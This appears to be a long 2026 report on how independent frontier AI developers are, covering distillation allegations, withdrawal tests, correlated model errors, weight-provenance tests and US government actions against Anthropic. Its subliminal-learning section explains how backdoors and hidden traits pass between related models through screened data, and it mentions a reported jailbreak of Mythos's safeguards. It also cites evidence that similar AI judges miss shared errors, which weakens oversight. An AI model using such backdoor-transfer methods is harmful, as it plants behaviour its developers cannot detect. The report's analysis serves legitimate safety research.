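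These remain allegations. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's attributions without its logs, and Anthropic competes with the accused labs and supports the chip export controls that it says distillation undermines. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits the day after its February disclosure. Still, the allegations are specific, and OpenAI has made a similar one. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

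### How the accused have replied

The three labs that Anthropic accused in February of distilling Claude had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The clearest reply came in July from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, after the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes his post). Xian said that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who called the accusation "political" and "reckless".

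Xian's reply answers the claim about Fable well. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert also thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable affected K3. But Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's traffic mostly concerns Anthropic's Opus models, which had been available for longer, and Xian's dates do not address that allegation.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the July accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's translation of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September it called the agencies' advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Both times, the ministry defended the method in general but did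 not address the fake accounts, which are the part of the allegation that other labs could not defend as normal practice.

### What Chinese researchers have published openly

Chinese researchers' own papers provide stronger evidence that they have trained on the outputs of American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its findings appear in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

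In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents.

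These admissions cover much less than the allegations. The projects used thousands of examples, whereas Anthropic alleges millions, and none of the three describes fake accounts. The admissions show that the method is ordinary in Chinese research and that Alibaba has used it, but not how Alibaba built its best models.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can save a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly. A developer that loses access to a rival's model therefore still has the answers it collected. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

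A model's behaviour can also suggest that it was trained on a rival's outputs. In January, users noticed that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Lambert attributes this kind of slip to training on Claude's replies. But those replies also appear all over the web, so a developer could train on some without ever querying Claude.

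### How much ability does distillation add?

Nobody has measured how much of any Chinese lab's ability comes from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure it. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

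The best estimate is indirect and comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It concludes, with little confidence, that training on a stronger model's outputs cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold but does not make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage. Some labs are that far behind. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Part of Epoch AI's evidence comes from several smaller Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. On a set of American mathematics competition problems, R1 scored 79.8%, the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, the one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. Size mattered less on an easier mathematics test, where even the smallest scored 83.9%, against R1's 97.3%. Epoch AI also considers Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, which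 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation saved in that case.

The alleged volumes are large enough to affect training. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of data. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which put the February figures for MiniMax and Moonshot at 150–400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's set of example answers. He expected that much data to improve the later stages of training, but thought the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect. His view of DeepSeek may be out of date, because Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to it in July, or 120–300 billion tokens on his assumption. But some of those exchanges were customers' requests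 that DeepSeek had allegedly relayed, and it may not have trained on all of them.

Lambert says that adding a particular teacher model's answers to the training data can unexpectedly make a student model worse, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. He also thinks distillation contributes less over time, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

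The accused labs clearly do work of their own. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes two changes to K3's design that Moonshot had published, one of which cuts the memory needed for long inputs. Copying Claude's answers would not have given Moonshot either design. Moonshot says these and other improvements made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for its previous model.

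### What would happen if access ended?

A follower that lost a several-fold saving in compute would have to make up the difference. If its training compute and that of the leaders both grow fivefold a year, the historical rate for frontier models, the cut-off adds to its lag as follows:

extra lag in months = 12 × ln(saving) ÷ ln 5

Losing a 1.5-fold saving would set the follower back about three months, a threefold saving about eight months, and a fivefold saving a full year. If better algorithms also made training three times as efficient every year, the delay from losing a threefold saving would fall to about five months. These figures assume that the follower loses the whole saving at once, but a real distiller would still have its stored answers and would fall behind gradually as they became out of date.

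A developer that loses access to one model can usually distil from another. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to distil Fable's cyber skills, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Developers can also distil from open-weight models, and a provider can't cut off their access by banning accounts if they run those models on their own chips.

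Recently tightened safeguards may test how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that early results showed its new measures left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. If distillation is the core of the Chinese labs' strategy, the models they train from now on should fall further behind, unless the labs find other models to distill. So far, growth in distillation has not closed the gap. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag of open models was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since.

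Withholding a model from the public is the surest protection against distillation. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. If the leading labs kept more of their best models private, followers would have fewer strong models to distill, even if nobody caught them doing it.

### American companies that build on Chinese models

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models.

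A developer can easily start from one company's open weights and train on another's outputs. In a research project, the American company Baseten took Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5.2 using 20,000 examples of that model's output. The training took about ten hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Baseten did this as a demonstration, but a company with little money could do the same. That work would not be enough to add a company to any reasonable count of frontier developers.

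The leading American labs can learn from Chinese ones without using their weights. Epoch AI notes that large labs still follow published research and can copy innovations from smaller ones, especially when the models are open. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published new methods. Using published methods does not make a lab dependent, because the publisher cannot later withdraw them.

### A withdrawal test

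A project therefore counts as an independent frontier developer if it would stay near the frontier after the upstream developer stopped releasing models or blocked access to them. "Near" has to mean within a fixed lag, such as the six or twelve months used earlier for the capability count. The table applies this test to four projects a year after the cut-off. The last three start three months behind the leader.

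| Project | Effect of the cut-off | Lag a year later | Within 6 months? | Within 12 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab that trains its own models and is level with the leader | None | About 0 months | Yes | Yes |
| A heavy distiller that saves threefold on compute | Loses the saving | About 11 months | No | Barely |
| A fine-tuner with no other base model | Keeps the old base | Up to 15 months | No | Probably not |
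| A fine-tuner that can switch to a base six months behind | Changes base | About 6 months | Borderline | Yes |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly count as independent, since neither needs a rival's model to train its next one. Moonshot's status is less clear, because it was about three months behind the frontier in December and is accused of large-scale distillation. If distillation gives it only a 1.5-fold saving, it would be about six months behind without it. On private tests, where open models trail by more, even a small loss could put it more than twelve months behind. So Moonshot counts as independent under a loose limit but may not under a strict one.

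The fine-tuner's result depends on how many companies still publish good weights. If Moonshot stopped publishing, a company that builds on Kimi could switch to Amazon's Ergo, which was about six months behind the leader in early December. Switching would not help if several publishers stopped together, which is possible because companies change their minds about openness. Epoch AI observes that Alibaba has shifted towards closed releases and Meta has backed away from the open strategy its chief executive championed in 2024, although Baidu became more open after DeepSeek's success. The publishers may also depend on the same upstream developer. If Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all rely on Claude, a successful block by Anthropic would slow every company that builds on their weights.

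The test can be too harsh, because it treats the follower as passive. A lab that distils today because it is cheap might spend the same money on its own data if it had to, and Chinese labs have strong reinforcement learning systems, in Lambert's view. Distillation also doesn't limit a model to its teacher's ability. Lambert cites Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which at one point was better than the larger Opus. He thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

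The test can also be too lenient, because it covers only models. A lab that passes might still depend on a rival's AI to write its code and run its experiments. If Alibaba does use Claude for research, losing Claude would slow its work even if Alibaba had never trained on Claude's answers.

### Weights that nobody can withdraw

One objection to the withdrawal test is that publishers cannot take back open weights. Once a company has a copy, it can run and modify the model for as long as it has chips. Anthropic warned in February that once distilled models are released openly, their capabilities spread beyond any government's control. On this view, a company with a copy of Kimi is already independent of Moonshot.

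Starting from open weights does make a developer more independent in one respect, which is its ability to survive. A company that has the weights keeps its product even if a rival raises prices or closes its account, so it is more secure than a company that rents access to Claude or GPT. If it built on Moonshot's weights, it could keep serving customers after Moonshot went bankrupt. Its copy would still work if a government took over every leading lab, unless that government ordered the company to stop using it. An American company that relies on a Chinese model has reason to worry about such an order, since CSET's translation refers to threats of American investigations and sanctions.

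Starting from open weights does not by itself keep a developer at the frontier. If the base is three months behind at the start and is never replaced, the developer passes the six-month limit after three months and the twelve-month limit after nine, unless its further training adds enough to slow this. Base models have improved faster since early 2026, so an old base is now a bigger handicap.

Whether such a developer counts as independent depends on the risk. A model that is no longer updated still limits what the leader can charge for work the model does well, so the company running it counts as a competitor for some time. The company also counts as a possible source of catastrophe from the day it has the weights, because withdrawing support doesn't make existing copies safer. But a company whose base model is a year old could not stop a leading lab's insiders from seizing power, even though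 nobody can take the model away.

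## Do models from different developers fail in the same ways?

Even if a developer would stay near the frontier without its rivals' models, its own models can still make the same mistakes as theirs. Engineers faced this problem with ordinary software in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method relies on the teams making independent errors. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their errors are independent, they fail together once in 100 million runs.

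Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

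Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs' errors had been independent, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, a difference of about 100 standard deviations, which chance could not explain. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong result because of rounding. The shared faults occurred at both universities, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused any of them. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing catches unusual mistakes but misses common ones. Both explanations could also apply to AI labs.

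The experiment used one small program written by students, and after strong criticism from supporters of N-version programming, the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the method might be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it was useless. AI-written programs seem to behave similarly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one experiment in which a majority vote among three versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models helped less than half as much as it would have if they failed independently.

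NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. The same difficulty applies to rare, catastrophic AI failures, so the ordinary mistakes that models share are only indirect evidence of whether they would also share catastrophic ones.

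### How researchers measure shared errors

Counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Suppose two independent models each answer 90% of questions correctly. They will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Two independent models with 50% accuracy match on only 50%. Researchers therefore subtract the overlap expected by chance:

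error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap)

A score of 0 means the models' errors overlap as much as those of independent models would, and 1 means the models are always right or wrong together. If each pair is right or wrong together on 90% of questions, the score is 0.44 for the more accurate pair and 0.8 for the less accurate pair.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version, CAPA, treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

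*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same answer to a question when both get it wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

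The chance figures assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true on a multiple-choice test. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They ran 38 models on ten benchmarks, and for each pair they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely each wrong answer was to be chosen. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than expected, by an average of about 0.14 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

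Error correlations can look much higher when they aren't corrected for how surprising each outcome was. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. But a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, so even independent forecasters would have shown a high correlation.

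### Do stronger models agree more?

They probably do. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Kim and colleagues found the same trend after controlling for company and model design.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested recent frontier models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two replies was better for 400 pairs with a known preferred reply. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight models. The formula that Hossain and colleagues use to convert a correlation into a number of independent judges is:

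effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For the three frontier models, this gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. A correlation of 0.56 also means that when one judge is wrong, another is wrong about 60% of the time. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to a β of nearly 0.6, well above the worst values on the industrial checklists.

Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this. If 4% of the labels were wrong, about half of each judge's apparent errors could be correct judgements that all three judges would share. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, so a weaker developer's model may be a more independent check, although it will miss more.

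Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often every model fails at once. For example, three models could each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three fail together a quarter of the time. If it is wrong exactly when only one of the first two is wrong, they never all fail together. Chen (2026) therefore measured joint failure directly in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, using 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, and errors in the automatic grading could explain some of these failures.

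Whether these overlaps matter depends on how people use the models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A rival can expose a flaw without a majority, but someone has to recognise that the rival is right.

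AI judges may not be good at recognising mistakes they share with the models they grade. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade answers without an answer key, and each gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5 model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

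### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges the evidence for excess agreement. If some questions are harder than others, independent models will fail on the same ones. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the kind of data Kim and colleagues had used, this time estimating each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some became negative.

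But the estimate of difficulty comes from the models themselves, so a blind spot shared by all of them looks the same as a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, the excess agreement disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions and models can explain away any pattern of agreement.

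The first dataset, which covered about 71 leading models, was not enough to show which explanation was right. The second covered 451 models, most of them open-weight, and these formed clusters that seemed to match the models' makers and families, which is evidence of genuine shared behaviour.

The cause of a shared failure matters for counting developers. If models fail on a question only because it is hard, a completely separate lab would probably fail on it too, so the shared failure is no reason to count existing labs as one. The cause makes no difference to a customer who relies on three models, because all three fail on the question either way.

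### Why might separate companies make the same mistakes?

Developers train on much of the same public internet, use similar neural networks and tune their models on human ratings in similar ways. Some allegedly train their models on the outputs of the same existing models. They may buy training material from the same contractors, such as Scale AI or Mercor, and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks.

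If each company's private choices mattered most, two models from one company would share far more errors than two from different companies. In the table, the difference is small.

| Test | Error correlation, same company | Error correlation, different companies |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, choosing the better reply | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

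Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer by only 2 to 7 percentage points. Having different developers is therefore weak evidence that two models will fail independently.

The studies provide much less evidence about which common influence is responsible. Kim and colleagues could explain 34% to 62% of the variation between pairs using company, accuracy and, for some models, design and size. Goel and colleagues found that an unusual architecture did not seem to make models much more diverse. Hossain and colleagues gave three open-weight models extra reinforcement learning based on human preferences, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15. This kind of training alone probably does not explain the high correlation among frontier models.

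Nobody has run a comparable experiment on shared data, contractors or distillation among the leading labs. Such an experiment would require training frontier models that differ in only one of these respects, and the labs do not disclose enough for outsiders to compare existing models instead. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs of models from the same developer, which removes the effect of distillation within a company but not of distillation from a rival.

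An outsider can at least look for models that are less alike. Tieman and Markou collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then compressed the replies from pairs of models together. If one model's text helps compress the other's, the two share patterns. After correcting for the mix of characters in the text, they found that the least similar pairs had about half the excess shared errors of the most similar (0.086 against 0.167). This is a correlation, and they did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

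### Testing whether two models share a base

Comparing two models' weights can prove that they have a common ancestor, which shared errors cannot do. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this. The test measures evidence against the null hypothesis that the two models' weights are independent, as they are when each developer starts training from its own random numbers.

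The test works because the units inside a layer of a neural network have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change what the network does. If two models are independent, the first model's original order should match the second model no better than a shuffled order does. If the second model descends from the first, each unit still resembles its counterpart, and shuffling destroys the match. When the original order matches better than each of 99 shuffled copies, the p-value is 0.01, meaning independent models would produce such a result only one time in 100.

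Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained further on 37.5% as many tokens as its base model. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

A developer could defeat this version by shuffling the units. A second version therefore matches the units separately in two parts of the network and checks whether the two matchings agree. It can compare models of different designs, and it still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee, but it gave the expected results on the 141 unrelated pairs.

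Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their weights, so an auditor could use these tests to check whether they trained separate base models. The tests would not detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues deliberately treat a model as independent if it had its own random initialization, even if its developer trained it entirely on a rival's outputs.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their weights private, so outsiders can compare only their models' outputs. Outputs are unreliable evidence of whether one model was built from another. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models did.

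*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a test for whether one model was derived from another. It can work from the suspect model's outputs, but the tester needs the original model's training data. The test also requires either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models. Anthropic could in principle use it to investigate a rival, but an outsider counting independent developers could not.

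### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also inherit a trait that its developer never sees in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They delete any reply that contains anything except numbers and train a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats much more often than before.

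More worrying traits can pass in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors and abilities transferred. One teacher was trained to count the letters in words, then answered ordinary instructions unrelated to counting. A student trained on those answers counted letters with 59.8% accuracy in the most successful version, compared with about 27% for the untrained model.

Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student generally had to share a base model. Their explanation is that two copies of a model respond to training in nearly the same way, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers also becomes more like the teacher in other ways. A student that started from different random weights would not be expected to do so.

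Later experiments mostly support this condition, though one found weak transfer between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and the open model OLMo in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher passed its preference for cats to a Qwen student, which named cats in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same million lists named cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none.

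*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) is the most systematic comparison, and it used small models with known histories. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal rose above that of every control student, and the median rise in those cases.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Share of runs | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
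| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models was possible but usually weak. It was easier when the student could learn from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word. With that method, a preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Providers of commercial models normally hide these probabilities, so the method is mainly available to developers that use open-weight teachers.

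Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA), or when the student's standing instructions changed after training. Tang and colleagues still found it when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Both teams mainly studied harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal.

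The risk is greatest when a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on data from a relative of the same model. If it trains Kimi further on text from another version of Kimi, the new model could inherit a hidden backdoor even if the company screened every line. A lab that trains its own base model on Claude's answers is less exposed to traits hidden in unrelated data, but its model can still pick up mistakes and habits that are visible in the answers. In experiments with ordinary prose, preferences have also passed between different model families, even after researchers removed every explicit reference to them.

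## How far can one government direct several separate developers?

One government can give the same order to labs whose models share no ancestor. Of the 12 organisations that had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, seven were American (xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, Nvidia and Inflection AI), three were Chinese (Z.ai, ByteDance and Huawei), and the other two were France's Mistral and Saudi Aramco. Two governments therefore had authority over ten of the 12. Of the eight developers that were definitely within 12 months of the leader in December 2026, five are American and three are Chinese. The three closest to the front are all American.

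If each government counts as one unit, with a share equal to its fraction of the developers, the effective number is about 2.4 for the list of 12 and 1.9 for the list of eight. This is the most pessimistic count, because it assumes that a government can direct every lab in its country and that the labs always obey.

### What puts a developer within a government's reach

A developer can have four kinds of tie to a country, and each gives the government there a different power.

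| Tie | What it lets the government do | How the developer might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters and incorporation | Give the company orders, fine it, or bar it from public contracts | Move abroad, if the government allows it |
| Staff | Restrict travel, or decide who may work on a model | Hire in other countries |
| Data centres | Search or seize the hardware, or stop its power supply | Train and run models elsewhere |
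| Chip supply | Refuse export licences for new chips | Keep using existing chips, or buy another country's |

The American labs usually have all four ties to the same country. Anthropic, for example, is a Delaware corporation with its head office in San Francisco. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, so the British government has some power over its staff, but its parent company is Californian. Mistral answers to the French government and the EU but needs American chips. Counting by chip supply would put nearly all of the 12 developers partly under American influence. Huawei, which makes its own chips, is the clearest exception. But headquarters are the best single basis for a count, because an order to a company's headquarters can take effect within hours, while a refusal to supply chips takes months to have an effect, as the earlier comparison of suppliers showed.

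### What the American government did in 2026

The table lists the five main interventions of the year.

| Date | Intervention | Legal power | Order or request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February and March | The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Procurement law | Order, binding the Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic kept its terms and sued |
| 2 June | The president set up early government access to new models | None over the labs | Request | OpenAI previewed its next model for officials |
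| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models | Export-control law | Order | Anthropic withdrew both models |
| 26 June | The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | None cited | Request | OpenAI complied and objected publicly |
| Early December | The NSA reportedly asked two labs to pause cryptography research | None reported | Request | The labs restricted their findings but announced no pause |

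### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its rivals OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

On 27 February, after a deadline passed without agreement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on social media that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes both statements. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have cut off most of Anthropic's computing power, because its suppliers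 Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military.

The formal designation in March was narrower. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. It also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the company's court filings. Anthropic estimated that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

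Hegseth had relied on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A federal district court in California heard the challenge under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the first designation on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second, reasoning that harm to one company's finances mattered less than judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict. The appeals judges were far more sympathetic to the Pentagon, according to *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, and Anthropic filed another petition to challenge the reaffirmation (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic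 Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against a critic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). A senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, replied that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the FASCSA designation.

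The appeals judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires hostile intent. FASCSA defines the risk as sabotage, unwanted functions and other manipulation of a product. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and similar actors. The majority held that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that on this reading any contractor becomes a risk if it can enforce limits on its product that the Pentagon finds unreasonable (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in court, but its concern applies to the whole industry. OpenAI and Google also set conditions on the use of their models, so the Pentagon can use the ruling as a threat against every American lab.

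Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### From voluntary access to a forced withdrawal

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber skills. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order explicitly does not authorise a licensing requirement. A president's order to federal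 agencies doesn't create a legal duty for a private company, so a lab could decline to take part.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop chip sales to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national.

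A letter from the US government required a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the reported jailbreak had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other models such as GPT-5.5 could find them too. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release and said its behaviour had damaged trust. Without the letter and the technical evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified the order.

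Anthropic complied and negotiated. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Four days later Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

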